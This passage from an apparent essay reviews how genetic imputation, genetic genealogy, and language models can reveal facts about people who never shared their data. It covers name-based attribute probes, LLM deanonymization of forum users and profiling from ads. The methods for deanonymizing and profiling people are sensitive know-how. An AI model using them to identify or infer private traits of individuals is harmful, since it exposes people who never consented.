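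The siblings usually reveal less. Each child has a one-in-two chance of inheriting any given parental copy, so two siblings carry three of their parents' four copies on average, and five siblings carry almost all of them. For a copy that no child inherited, the researchers use how common each version is in the population. When they have samples from a child and one parent, the copy that the child did not get from that parent must have come from the other parent, and they use the population frequencies for the other parent's remaining copy.

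A child's DNA can reveal much more about a person than a sibling's can. Ruth was tested for her mother's disease, and the result left her sister Nora's chance of having the gene at one in two. But if Nora had a daughter who tested positive, and the disease had never appeared in the father's family, Nora would almost certainly have the gene.

Researchers impute parents' genotypes to separate the effects of the genes a child inherits from the effects of the parents' genes on the home the child grows up in, not to investigate particular parents. In *Imputing Parental Genotypes Through Mendelian Imputation*, van de Weijer, Bassett and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue that imputation can require the parent's consent. If one parent is missing, the imputed genotype can be traced to that parent, because researchers store it with the child's data and the child has only one other biological parent.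 That makes it personal data about an identifiable individual. They argue that errors don't change this, because an insurer or employer could discriminate on the basis of a wrong genotype as easily as a right one.

If both parents are missing from the data, van de Weijer and colleagues think the imputed data are probably not personal, because the method produces an average of the two parents that matches neither. This part of their argument is weak. Where all four parental copies are A, the average shows that each parent is AA. The child's record also links the average to two people, just as it links a single imputed genotype to one.

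Van de Weijer and colleagues consider two arguments that the child's consent is enough. One is that the only certain part of the parent's imputed genotype is the half that the child inherited, which the child agreed to share. The other is that an imputed genotype is a kind of family history, which patients and research volunteers report all the time. They reply to both arguments that most people who give DNA to a research collection don't know that anyone could use it to reconstruct a parent's genotype, so their consent probably doesn't cover that use. Better consent forms could fix this problem, so the reply doesn't show that an informed child would lack the authority to agree.

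Family history can also be a difficult case. In the early 2000s, a woman in a twin study at Virginia Commonwealth University received a questionnaire that reportedly asked whether her father had suffered from depression. Her father complained to the federal office that oversees research. The office ruled that the university's ethics board had not properly considered whether relatives were also subjects of the research. A review of the board's procedures led to a temporary suspension of human research at the university.

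Consent can be missing for five reasons, which van de Weijer and colleagues treat differently:

| Why there is no consent | What van de Weijer and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| The person has died | Respect any wishes the person expressed; otherwise treat the case like one of the next two |
| Nobody asked | Ask before imputing |
| The person did not reply | An ethics board decides whether the relatives' consent is enough |
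| The person refused | Do not impute |
| The person agreed and later withdrew | Do not impute |

If researchers can't find out why a person's data are missing, they should assume that the person refused. This would rule out much research. UK Biobank, a large British research collection, invited 9.2 million people and recruited about 500,000, and van de Weijer and colleagues could not tell how many of the rest had refused and how many had not replied. As far as they know, no current study checks why a parent's data are missing before imputing them.

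The Icelandic company deCODE genetics has the genotypes of around 150,000 Icelanders and a genealogy of the country that goes back to the late 1600s. It combined them to estimate the genotypes of volunteers' close relatives, who had not agreed to take part, and planned to link the estimates to hospital records. Iceland's data protection authority refused to allow this without the relatives' consent. deCODE then proposed to generate the estimates during each analysis with medical records instead of storing them, and the authority accepted. This reduces the risk that somebody will steal or misuse the estimates, but the research still includes the relatives, some of whom may not want to be included.

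### The rules that followed

Most of the rules on genetic genealogy concern what police may search, and only some protect the relatives they find. The US Justice Department's 2019 interim policy allows searches in unsolved murders and sex crimes, in other violent crimes that pose a serious continuing threat, and to identify the remains of suspected murder victims. Investigators must first try the CODIS DNA database and other reasonable leads. They must also identify themselves to the genealogy service, and may use only services that tell their customers about police searches. The policy covers federal agencies and others that the department funds for this work. It appeared to still be in force in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advances in DNA Analysis* (2025), but it is not a law and the department can change it at any time.

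In 2021 Maryland and Montana became the first states to regulate police searches for relatives in consumer DNA databases. Montana requires a warrant. Maryland requires a judge's approval, limits searches to serious crimes, and allows only databases whose users have been told about police searches and consented to them. Maryland police also need written consent to take a sample from a relative who is not a suspect, and may not secretly collect DNA from someone who has refused. These rules would have prevented police from acting as they did in a Florida case described by The Intercept, in which they suspected a woman's son or daughter and obtained her DNA by telling her they were trying to identify a dead relative.

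Maryland has not fully put its law into effect. The law requires genetic genealogists to hold a licence, but in March 2026 officials were still working out the cost of a licensing board and planning to request funding, according to the Maryland Governor's Office of Crime Prevention and Policy's *Forensic Genetic Genealogical DNA Analysis and Search (FGGS) Sub-Panel Virtual Meeting* (2026). The document's comparison of four states' laws also covers Utah, which passed rules in 2023, and Florida, which set up a grant programme in 2024. It lists protections for third parties who are not suspects only in Maryland and Utah.

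The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, but courts have not settled how it applies to identifying suspects through their relatives' DNA. In *State v. Carbo*, Minnesota's Supreme Court held that a man who left DNA at a crime scene had abandoned it, so police needed no warrant to analyse it. Two justices thought that such a detailed profile deserved protection. In *State v. Hartman*, decided under the state's own constitution, a Washington appeals court doubted that a suspect had any privacy interest in stretches of DNA that he shared with relatives. Under that reasoning, relatives can give away the shared stretches, even though those stretches led police to him.

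It is also hard to find someone who can challenge these searches in court. The Intercept explains that a suspect may lack standing because the police searched other people's profiles, while a cousin whose profile they searched may struggle to prove any harm. *Rethinking Maryland v. King Amid the Changing Landscape of Technology and Privacy* (2026), by the law student Jared Vornhagen for the Petrie-Flom Center, lists as unanswered whether police need a warrant to obtain a relative's DNA from a testing company. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear a challenge to the warrantless testing of DNA from a man's rubbish, Law360's *Justices Won't Review John Doe Warrant, Trash DNA Test* reported in October 2026, which leaves the conviction in place without deciding the issue for other cases. In June 2026 the court held that police carry out a search when they use a geofence warrant to make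 technology companies hand over users' location data, according to Law360's *Justices Clarify Geofence Warrant Standards*, but that ruling was not about DNA.

A company's rules can greatly affect people who have never taken a test. In 2019 GEDmatch began excluding profiles from police searches unless their owners opted in. By July 2020 only 280,000 of its 1.45 million users had done so. On the assumptions above, the change reduced the chance that a police search would find a given person's third cousin from 57% to about 15%. But the protection was unreliable. A hack that month briefly opened every profile to police searches, and The Intercept found that several genealogists had used a loophole to see profiles whose owners had opted out. One was Margaret Press, a founder of the DNA Doe Project, which identifies human remains. She acknowledged that the group had used such profiles between May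 2019 and January 2021, and said she regretted discouraging her team from reporting the loophole.

A company can also fail and sell its data. The testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and sold its customers' saliva samples and genetic data to the TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit set up by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki. A data breach in 2023 had already exposed information about nearly 7 million people (Smalley, 2026, *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings*). In July 2026 a bankruptcy court approved a $46.75 million settlement for people with claims over the breach, and more than 40 states announced they would share another $18 million (Law360, *States Will Get $18M From 23andMe Ch. 11 For Data Breach*). California's separate $6 million settlement was awaiting court approval in October (California Attorney General's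 Office, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation*).

Customers still have the right to ask the company to delete their data. A customer's brother who never took a test has no account to delete, even though the company's new owner holds about half of his DNA in the customer's file.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

Genetic genealogy can make a person easy to find through a DNA database even if they have done everything possible to stay out of it. Natalie Ram, the law professor who reviewed Barocas and Levy's work, told The Intercept that she could cut off her siblings and tell them nothing about her life, and their DNA would still be informative about her. Ruth's posts about their mother are informative about Nora in the same way, and Nora has no more control over them than Ram has over her siblings' DNA.

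Both methods also combine a private clue with ordinary public records. The DNA match led police to a family, and they then used censuses and newspapers to identify DeAngelo. A chatbot that connects Ruth's posts with the dental supplier's staff list does something similar, although it usually starts with a name and looks for a fact, while the police were looking for the name.

The comparison is weakest where a model infers social facts. A parent passes on either copy of a gene with a probability of one-half in every family and every generation, but the probability that a churchgoer's friend also goes to church differs between towns and changes over time. An observer has to estimate it from data that may not represent the person in question. One third cousin can lead an investigator to the right family, but one churchgoing friend raised the estimate for Nora only from 10% to 40%. The finding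 that 2% of a population is enough therefore doesn't apply to inferences about religion, politics or income.

Police could also check their conclusion with DNA tests, which cleared the man in Oregon and confirmed that the crime-scene DNA was DeAngelo's. No laboratory test can check a model's guess that Nora is religious. Most people who rely on the guess will never ask her whether it is right, and if someone did, she would have to disclose what she had kept private or risk suspicion by refusing to answer.

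The inference about Nora's disease is an exception because it depends on genetics. If Ruth's account of the diagnosis is accurate and the model has identified the right Nora, the one-in-two chance follows from the laws of inheritance. A blood test could give a definite answer, but Nora may have decided that she doesn't want to know.

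## What a model infers from a name alone

Someone who knows only the name Nora Ellery can guess that she is a woman and that her first language is English, even if she has never gone online. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) tested language models on people's names, including those of 303 ordinary residents of the European Union. For these residents they used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gave the right answer 45% of the time. Most of its correct answers were about traits that a name tends to reveal or that most people share, and there is little sign that it had information about the individuals.

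### How the probe works

The method comes from WikiMem, a probe that Staufer built for models whose inner workings are open to researchers. WikiMem takes a sentence stating a fact, such as "Nora Ellery's occupation is accountant", and measures the probability the model assigns to it. It then does the same with the true value replaced by each of 100 false ones of the same kind, such as "carpenter", taken from Wikidata, a public database. If the true value is the most probable, WikiMem counts the fact as memorised. It repeats the test with eleven wordings, because small changes in a sentence can change the result.

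Ranking values by raw probability would favour common ones, so WikiMem compares each value's probability with the one the model gives it for a generic subject, "this person". Suppose the model gives "nurse" a probability of 4% for "this person" and 5% for Nora, and gives "beekeeper" 0.1% and 1%. "Nurse" is still more probable for Nora, but "beekeeper" ranks higher because her name makes it ten times as likely and "nurse" only 1.25 times as likely.

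WikiMem also corrects for what similar-looking names suggest, using scrambled versions such as "Nora Lelery". If P(*v* | *n*) is the probability of value *v* after name *n*, the score is

score(*v*) = log [P(*v* | Nora) / P(*v* | this person)] − average of log [P(*v* | similar name) / P(*v* | this person)]

The probability for "this person" appears in both terms and cancels out, so WikiMem in effect compares Nora with people with similar names. If the model gives "female" 95% for Nora Ellery and 90% for Nora Lelery, the score is close to zero, even though the model is almost certain that Nora is a woman. The correction removes most of what the model would infer about anyone with a similar name.

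On this measure, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B ranked the true value first in 38.8% of sentences about well-known people and 22.4% of sentences about lesser-known people. Even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, which Nora lacks.

Outsiders can't measure the probability that a commercial chatbot assigns to a sentence of their choice. Staufer and Morehouse therefore adapted the probe into a tool called LMP2, which prompts the model to repair a sentence whose last word is cut short, such as "Nora Ellery's eye colour is bl". Each feature has up to five wordings, and each wording is used once with the first two letters of the true answer and 20 times with random two-letter beginnings, which replace the false values. A feature with one true answer therefore needs up to 105 questions.

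LMP2 subtracts the model's results for "Person" and then ranks the answers almost entirely by how often the model gave them. For models that return no probabilities, LMP2 counts each answer as a vote and ignores it if the same question about "Person" produced the same answer.

Unlike WikiMem, LMP2 does not correct for similar names, and this matters most for gender. When Staufer and Morehouse ran both probes on Llama 3.1 8B with the same famous people, gender counted as memorised in 5.6% of sentences with WikiMem and 53.9% with LMP2. Staufer had suggested that safety restrictions explained WikiMem's low figure. A simpler explanation is that WikiMem removes the information a first name gives about gender and LMP2 leaves it in, although the probes also differ in other ways.

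### Famous and invented people

Staufer and Morehouse first ran LMP2 on eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3, Cohere's Command A and three small open models. They tested 50 features, from eye colour to criminal convictions, on famous people and on 100 invented names. Questions about invented people have no true answers, so they compared the two groups using a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is high when a model's answers converge on one value.

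Confidence was consistently higher for famous people. GPT-4o's scores clustered near 1 for them and around 0.2 to 0.3 for invented names. Its scores for the 303 ordinary people fell in between, with one peak at low confidence and another at high. The researchers did not test the other seven models on ordinary people.

This suggests the probe can distinguish a name the model has learned well from one that was not in its training data. It is weaker evidence that the model had learned anything about the ordinary people. Staufer and Morehouse made the invented names by pairing first names and surnames from different origins, to make sure nobody had them. A Portuguese first name with a Japanese surname gives conflicting clues about language and nationality, whereas most real Portuguese names give consistent ones. A model could therefore be more confident about the real names without having learned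 anything about the people. Invented names with both parts from the same country would have been a better control.

High confidence also didn't mean that an answer was right. GPT-4o's answers about famous people's net worth had an average confidence of 0.85 but a precision of 1%. Many models repeatedly described people as ambidextrous.

### What GPT-4o got right about ordinary people

The 303 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They lived in 19 EU countries, and 62% were men. Each participant entered a full name, chose three of the 50 features and typed in the true answers. LMP2 then showed the model's top guesses, and the participant judged whether they were correct.

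| Feature | Participants who tested it | GPT-4o's top guess correct | Said the fact was online | GPT-4o's precision for famous people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94.4% | 87% | 99% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 82.9% | 44% | 88% |
| Native language | 56 | 77.8% | 66% | 92% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 74.3% | 33% | 92% |
| Religion or worldview | 32 | 42.4% | 18% | 64% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38.5% | 33% | 70% |
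| Occupation | 30 | 6.7% | 83% | 61% |
| Height | 47 | 0% | 19% | 34% |

GPT-4o also got only 2 of 44 birth dates right. The probe may have caused some of these failures, because it asks for one repaired word, which often truncates dates and multi-word answers.

The overall figure of 45% depends heavily on what participants chose to test. According to the paper's counts, gender, sexual orientation, native language, eye colour and hair colour accounted for 265 of the 421 correct guesses. GPT-4o was right 26% of the time on all the other features combined. If more people had chosen to test their height, the average would have been lower.

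Staufer and Morehouse also report that GPT-4o predicted 11 of the 50 features with at least 60% accuracy. One of the 11 is the number of people the participant has killed, which GPT-4o got right for seven of the eight people who tested it. Another is awards received, which only three people tested.

### Comparison with always giving the commonest answer

If the people who tested gender had the same mix as the whole sample, always answering "male" would have been right 62% of the time. GPT-4o was right 94% of the time, but it could have reached that score from first names alone. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) found the same accuracy when a model had only the names of social media users. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), which tested newer models, found that Claude Haiku and Gemini chose the more common gender for 94.4% and 95.7% of the unambiguous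 names they labelled. For the most ambiguous names, every tool it tested was right only about 51% or 52% of the time.

GPT-4o's 83% accuracy on sexual orientation is no evidence that a model can infer it from a name, because the paper does not report how many of the 61 people who tested the model were heterosexual. If 90% were, always answering "heterosexual" would have been right for 55 of them, while GPT-4o was right for 51. GPT-4o does better than that constant answer only if fewer than about 84% were heterosexual.

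Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o did more than give the most common answer. It was fairly accurate for both brown-eyed and blue-eyed people, whereas a model that always answered "brown" would be wrong about everyone with blue eyes. They found a similar pattern for gender, hair colour and sexual orientation. They call this analysis exploratory because some groups were tiny, and acknowledge that the model may have used clues in the names.

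Their argument shows that GPT-4o was not giving everyone the same answer, but a model can vary its answers without knowing anyone's eye colour. Portugal and Poland were among the countries with the most participants. Suppose 100 people from each country take the test, and 60 of the Poles and 15 of the Portuguese have blue eyes and the rest have brown. A model that recognises the origin of a name could answer "blue" for every Pole and "brown" for every Portuguese. It would be right about 145 of the 200 people, or 72.5%, including 60 of the 75 with blue eyes. A model that always answered "brown" would be right about 125.

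Another problem is that the hints in the probe could give away the answer. For each participant with blue eyes, GPT-4o received sentences ending in "bl", and for each participant with brown eyes, sentences ending in "br". The random beginnings always included a vowel, so "bl" and "br" could come only from the participant's own answer. A model can complete "eye colour is bl" as "blue" without any information about the person. Beginnings such as "fe" for "female" or "ga" for "gay" could also turn up at random, but each had only about a one-in-twelve chance of being among the 20.

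The hint doesn't guarantee a correct result, because GPT-4o could turn many of the random beginnings into the same wrong answer, which would then outrank the true one. However, this seems to have been uncommon in the validation test on Llama 3.1 8B. LMP2 counted 53.0% of sentences about famous people as memorised with no random beginnings, and 53.5% with 20. Staufer and Morehouse conclude that more than 20 would make little difference. The result also suggests that the false beginnings hardly competed with the true one. A test that left out the true letters would show how much GPT-4o's accuracy depended on them.

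### Knowledge of the person or inference from the name

Participants reported that GPT-4o was right 60.8% of the time about facts they had seen or put online, and 32.2% of the time about other facts. The model may have memorised what was online, but the facts people put online may also be easier to guess. Gender is the clearest example, since 87% of those who tested it said theirs was online and a first name usually reveals it.

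Occupation is a better test of memorisation, because it is often online but hard to guess from a name. Of the 30 people who tested it, 25 said theirs was online, and GPT-4o got only two right, even with the first two letters as a hint. It did much better on famous people's occupations, with a precision of 61%. Only a third of the people who tested eye colour said theirs was online, yet GPT-4o was right about most of them.

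Differences in accuracy between names also suggest that memorisation wasn't the main cause. Accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% for those who thought it didn't. It was slightly lower for rare names (45.6%) than for common ones (50.0%). If memorisation were the main cause, it should have been higher for rare names, because fewer people share them.

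GPT-4o most likely inferred gender and native language largely from the name. Its success with eye colour, hair colour and sexual orientation probably came from some mixture of the name, common values and the two-letter hints. The results don't rule out that it had memorised something about a few participants.

In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, a follow-up published in March 2026, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues accept that nobody can tell from a model's output alone whether it memorised a fact, inferred it or guessed it from base rates. They make an exception for some facts about famous people, such as a full date of birth, which a model has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of guessing. This is convincing only if the match is exact, and the original study's automatic scoring also accepted answers that were merely similar to the truth. The study's results for birth dates are also inconsistent,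 with 83% precision but zero recall for GPT-4o.

The follow-up lists nine difficulties in testing what models associate with people. One is that many people share a name, so an answer about "Jane Doe" may be about someone else. Adding a town would help identify the right person, but could also lead the model to rely on stereotypes about that town. The probe also works only in English and the Latin alphabet. Staufer and colleagues recommend that future tools compare a person with several generic subjects. They also recommend recording the exact questions, the model version and the time, so that someone who wants to challenge an answer has evidence of it.

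### More sensitive traits and newer models

A name can also reveal ethnicity or religion. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on official records. Working from names, the best model correctly identified US voters' self-reported race 84.7% of the time, compared with 68.2% for an established statistical method that combines surnames with addresses. Adding details such as party registration raised the models' best result to 86.7%. The samples were balanced between groups, so a model could not have scored well by always guessing the largest group in the population. The models also identified the religious sect of Lebanese voters 64.3% of the time and the caste of people in Indian land records 74.0% of the time.

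These results apply more directly to people who never shared their data than those of the GPT-4o study do. The people were in the records because they had registered to vote or had a connection to land, and the models could classify them even if they had never posted anything.

Software could infer ethnicity from names before chatbots existed. *NameBERT* (2026) describes an earlier program, trained on about 215,000 names from Wikipedia, that sorted names into 12 ethnic groups with a reported accuracy of about 85%. Language models make this easier because users can choose their own categories without collecting names and training a program. According to *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026), language models have also predicted nationality much better than older neural networks because of the general knowledge they acquired in training.

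Getting several traits right for the same person is much harder than getting one right. In the study of social media users, a model given only names was right about gender for 94% of people, race or ethnicity for 69% and age group for 35%. It got all three right for 23%.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may have memorised more about ordinary people. Staufer and Morehouse included GPT-5 in their tests of famous and invented people but not in the study of EU residents. They also tested the models without web search. A model with web search could find Nora's employer on the staff list. A model would have little chance of identifying her mother's disease from Nora's name alone. Nine participants asked GPT-4o about their own medical conditions, and it was wrong every time.

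### How participants reacted

Participants said that 87% of the outputs did not violate their privacy and that 4% did. They were unsure about the rest. Even when GPT-4o was right, they called only 5% of its answers violations. The figure was higher for sexual orientation, at about 10% (6 of 61). The most common reaction was "neutral", at 68%, followed by confusion and surprise.

Yet 72% of participants wanted language models to erase or correct the personal data the models generate. Their reasons included ownership of their data, fear of misuse and concern about errors. One wrote that "it's my data and only I should decide how to use it". Whether the legal right to erasure covers such output, and whether developers can remove it from a model, are separate questions.

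These results are compatible because the questions were different. The question about violations concerned a particular guess about a feature the participant had chosen, while the question about control covered anything a model might generate about them and followed a short explanation of the right to erasure. People can not mind that a model guessed their eye colour and still want to be able to correct what it might tell others about their health.

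Participants might also have reacted more strongly if they had tested more sensitive features. In an earlier survey by Staufer and Morehouse, 155 EU residents were most concerned about a model knowing or making up their phone number, home or medical condition. But only four of the 303 participants chose to test their phone number, and only nine a medical condition. They were also testing themselves and saw the answers privately. They might have reacted differently if an employer or landlord had asked about them.

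In the earlier survey, 68% thought a model might answer personal questions about them because they had posted the information on social media, and only 37% thought it could guess accurately from patterns. One of the 303 participants was unconcerned about erasure because they were careful about what they made public. Such care can reduce what a model memorises or looks up, but it does not stop it from inferring things from a name.

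## What models infer from other people's posts, photographs and records

A model can infer little from a name. Ruth's posts, the neighbour's photograph and a hospital's files contain far more information, and a model can process them faster and more cheaply than a person could. But most experiments on such material are about the person who wrote the posts or uploaded the pictures, and few are about people like Nora, who never shared their own data.

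### Posts and the people who write them

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment with large language models, tested how well nine models could infer eight personal attributes, including age, sex, location, occupation and income, from comments on Reddit, a discussion site where most people post under pseudonyms. The experiment used 5,814 comments by 520 users. The best model's first answer was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three answers was right about 95% of the time. Using the model cost about a hundredth as much as using human readers.

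A model's answer counted as right if it matched what the researchers had concluded from reading the same profiles. The people who wrote the comments never confirmed those conclusions. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible facts, and the researchers recorded only 1,184, or 28%. They placed three-quarters of those in the two easiest of five difficulty levels. The 85% is therefore how often a model found facts that a careful reader could also find, usually without much effort. A model would probably do worse on a randomly chosen fact about a randomly chosen user.

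In later work, *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained simple programs on Reddit comments by people who had stated their gender, age, country or personality type on the site. They scored the programs with macro F1, which combines precision and recall, gives every group equal weight and runs from 0 to 1. The programs scored higher than always guessing the most common group, by 0.25 for gender and by 0.20 to 0.23 for personality traits.

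These margins are smaller than they look. If two groups are equally common, the baseline of always naming the same group scores 0.33, and tossing a coin scores 0.50. A coin would beat the baseline by 0.17, and the program for gender would score about 0.59. Agarwalla and Sayer had also narrowed their tests to the combinations of topic and trait that looked most promising. The signal in short comments is real but weak, at least for programs much simpler than a current language model.

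A model can also try to work out who wrote a set of posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a model with web search a summary of a person's posts and asked it to identify the person. They tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They first removed the links and other direct identifiers, then used the links to check the answers. The model correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. When it named someone, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

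Another test used transcripts of interviews in which scientists told Anthropic how they used AI. Anthropic had removed some details before publishing them. The model named 11 people from 33 interviews that discussed the scientist's past research. Lermen and colleagues found details in two of the transcripts that did not fit the named person. They counted the other nine as correct but had no independent way to confirm them.

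Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the Hacker News figure comes from easy cases. People who link a forum account to their professional profile have not tried to stay anonymous, so they may have written more freely. The method also works much better when there is more overlapping information. In a test that matched two sets of film discussions by the same Reddit users, it identified 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of people who had mentioned ten or more. In both cases, 90% of the matches were correct.

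Lermen and colleagues argue that a cautious attacker should make no more wrong guesses about ordinary users than about the people they tested. Even so, precision depends on how many of the targets have an account to find:

precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

π is the share of targets who have an account in the collection. The attacker picks the right account for a share *T* of those people and a wrong one for a share *M*. The attacker also picks an account for a share *F* of the targets who have none. Suppose *T* is 50%, *M* is 5% and *F* is 2%. Precision is then 91% if every target has an account, but 68% if only one in ten does.

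People who never post have no account to find, so any match for them is wrong and attributes a stranger's words to them. If Nora has never posted and an employer searches for her forum posts, any it finds are someone else's. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one target in 10,000 had an account, their method could find 9% of those accounts at 90% precision. That would require *F*, the rate of false matches among people without an account, to be about one in a million. They measured it on roughly 5,000 such people, and a single false match would have reduced the estimated precision to about 4%. The estimate therefore depends on their having seen no false matches at that setting, and 5,000 people are too few to establish a rate of one in a million.

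Lermen and colleagues describe their method as suitable for text written by or about a person, but their experiments used people's own words. The results still affect people whom others write about, because an author's pseudonym also protects everyone in the posts. If Ruth had written about her mother's illness under an invented username, a reader would have to identify Ruth before the posts revealed anything about Nora. A model that can identify Ruth for a few dollars can therefore link the posts to both sisters. Naming other people can also help identify the author. If Ruth mentioned Nora by name, a model could use the dental supplier's staff list to help work out which town Ruth's family lives in.

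### Adverts shown to people who wrote nothing

In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) tested what a model could infer from the adverts Facebook had shown to 891 Australians. The participants had installed a browser extension that recorded the adverts, and had answered a questionnaire about themselves. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 435,000 adverts, but nothing the participants had written. The model described the text and images of each advert, summarised what the adverts in each browsing session suggested about the viewer, and combined the summaries into a profile.

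In UNSW Media's *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026), the lead researcher, Baiyu Chen, explained that adverts contain clues about users because advertising systems choose them based on users' behaviour and what the systems have inferred about them. A model that reads the adverts is therefore partly recovering what the platform had already inferred.

Chen and colleagues compared the model with a strategy of always giving the most common answer in the Australian population, taken from the census and an election survey. This comparison is misleading for several traits because the participants differed from the population. The last column of the table gives the score for always giving the most common answer among the participants, as far as it can be worked out from the published figures.

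| Trait | Model correct | Commonest answer in the population | Commonest answer among participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 76% | 36% | 64% |
| Employment | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| Education | 44% | 22% | at least 39% |
| Party preference | 42% | 3% | at least 24% |
| Age group | 41% | 21% | at least 21% |
| Income group | 9% | 9% | at least 9% |

The gender figures show how the last column was calculated. The test counted only men and women, and the population's more common gender made up 36% of participants, so the other made up 64%. Always guessing that other gender cuts the model's lead over a constant guess from 40 percentage points to about 13. Education had three groups, and the population's most common one contained 22% of participants. One of the other two must have contained at least 39%, so the model's lead over always guessing that group was at most about five points. The party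 figures don't show whether the model beat a constant guess, because one party could have had anywhere from a quarter of the participants to nearly all of them.

An attacker would not know the mix of participants in advance, so the population is a reasonable baseline for what an outsider could achieve, but it is a poor guide to how much information the adverts contain. The evidence is strongest for gender, where the model did about equally well on men and women, and for age, where its guesses were off by less than one of the seven age groups on average. The adverts did not help it pick the right income group.

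A single browsing session gave the model much less information, and it inferred gender correctly only 59% of the time. On a sample of 100 sessions, six human judges averaged 74%, and the best of the newer models, GPT-5, reached 76%. The main change from earlier methods is the lower cost. Chen and colleagues estimate that the model was 223 times cheaper than the judges.

The participants wrote none of the adverts, but they had Facebook accounts, and their behaviour there had influenced which adverts they saw. They also volunteered to hand the adverts over. Chen and colleagues warn that an ordinary-looking extension, such as a coupon finder, could collect the same data without its users realising. Someone who reads Facebook but never posts would be at risk. Nora has no account, so she has no feed of adverts to collect.

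### People whom others describe

Few published experiments test what a program can infer about someone from what other people write. One that comes close predates today's language models. Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2017), in *Writer Profiling Without the Writer's Text*, selected Twitter users who had described themselves, for example, as a father, a vegetarian or an atheist. They trained a program to predict these attributes using only tweets that others had sent to the person. For comparison, they also trained it on the person's own tweets, and on everything the person's contacts had tweeted to anyone.

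| Attribute | Always the commonest answer | Person's own tweets | Contacts' tweets to anyone | Tweets sent to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 52% | 75% | 72% | 80% |
| Religion | 63% | 72% | 79% | 74% |
| Diet | 51% | 56% | 54% | 63% |
| Extroversion | 65% | 65% | 64% | 67% |

Gender is easy to infer because people address each other as "bro" or "ladies". Predictions of religion and diet also improved substantially on a constant guess, while predictions of extroversion barely did. Jurgens and colleagues conclude that what friends say to a person is generally more informative than what the person says. That fits most of the table, but not the results for age, where people's own tweets gave the smallest errors and the tweets they received gave the largest.

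Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the first few senders, with little more after about 20. Closer contacts were more informative about gender and age, but Jurgens and colleagues found no such pattern for religion, diet or extroversion. They suggest that people adjust their speech to suit a friend's visible traits, but may not know about the others.

The recipients could not edit these messages. In a simulation, they could make the program's predictions less accurate by attracting new correspondents of a different kind. If they chose the new correspondents knowing exactly how the program worked, adding 25% more reduced the accuracy of its predictions of gender, religion and extroversion to about the level of chance. A real person would have to persuade strangers to write in the right way and as often as existing friends.

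The recipients had still supplied a lot of data. They had accounts and had stated the attributes publicly, and each had received at least 100 tweets, many probably in reply to their own posts. Ruth, by contrast, writes about her sister, not to her. A post about someone may state more facts than a message to them, but it has fewer of the casual forms of address that made gender so easy to predict.

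In PAN's *Celebrity Profiling 2020* (2020), part of a series of text analysis competitions, teams predicted the age, gender and occupation of 400 celebrities from their followers' tweets. The best entry scored 0.58 overall, compared with 0.33 for random guessing and 0.63 for a simple program that read the celebrities' own tweets. It predicted occupation as well as that program did (0.71 against 0.70, with random guessing at 0.25). This result is unlikely to carry over fully to ordinary people, because many people follow a footballer out of an interest in football, while Nora's friends did not choose her because she works in payroll.

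Court decisions are a clearer example of text written about people by others. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Nyffenegger and colleagues, in which models often identified the subjects of Wikipedia articles when their names were hidden but struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. Memorisation may explain the difference, because training data contains far more about people with Wikipedia articles than about most people who go to court.

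Chatbot users also provide facts about other people. In the experiment reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), participants disclosed details about friends and relatives. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) mentions a journalist who pasted other people's WhatsApp messages into a chatbot to get help with an article. An assistant that takes notes at a meeting processes the words of everyone present, including people who never agreed to it.

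Hussain and colleagues used 97 invented situations, such as someone sending a group photo or a contact list, to test whether eight open models could recognise that shared data belonged to more than one person. Six of the models did so more than 90% of the time. Seven of the eight scored below 74% when asked to identify the other people affected, and five scored below 77% when asked whether sharing was appropriate.

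The low scores are worrying, but the high ones are less impressive. The data in every situation belonged to several people, and sharing it was always inappropriate, so a model that always answered "yes" to the first question and always objected on the second would have scored 100% on both. The models were also old by 2026. The test measured whether a model noticed the other people, not what it could infer about them. *InferPriv* (2026) does examine inference, but it covers what an assistant's replies on a user's behalf reveal about that user.

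For a proper test, researchers would recruit people who have no accounts and ask them for the facts the model is meant to infer. The model would receive only what other people had written. The sample would have to include people whose relatives post little or nothing, since leaving them out would exaggerate how many people a model can infer things about. The test would also have to allow the model to give no answer.

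The researchers would also need to separate inference from lookup. Suppose a model reads posts by the relatives of people without accounts and names 40 of those people as diabetic, 30 of them correctly. For 20 of those 30, a relative had stated the diagnosis, and the model only had to find it. Of the other 20 people named, 10 have diabetes. If picking 20 people by age and town alone would have found 6 with diabetes, the posts let the model infer the condition of about 4 more.

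A further comparison would give the model posts by the relatives of strangers, like the control in the Twitter study of next-word prediction. Even in a careful study, the people who most want to avoid sharing their data would be the least likely to volunteer the true answers to researchers.

### Photographs

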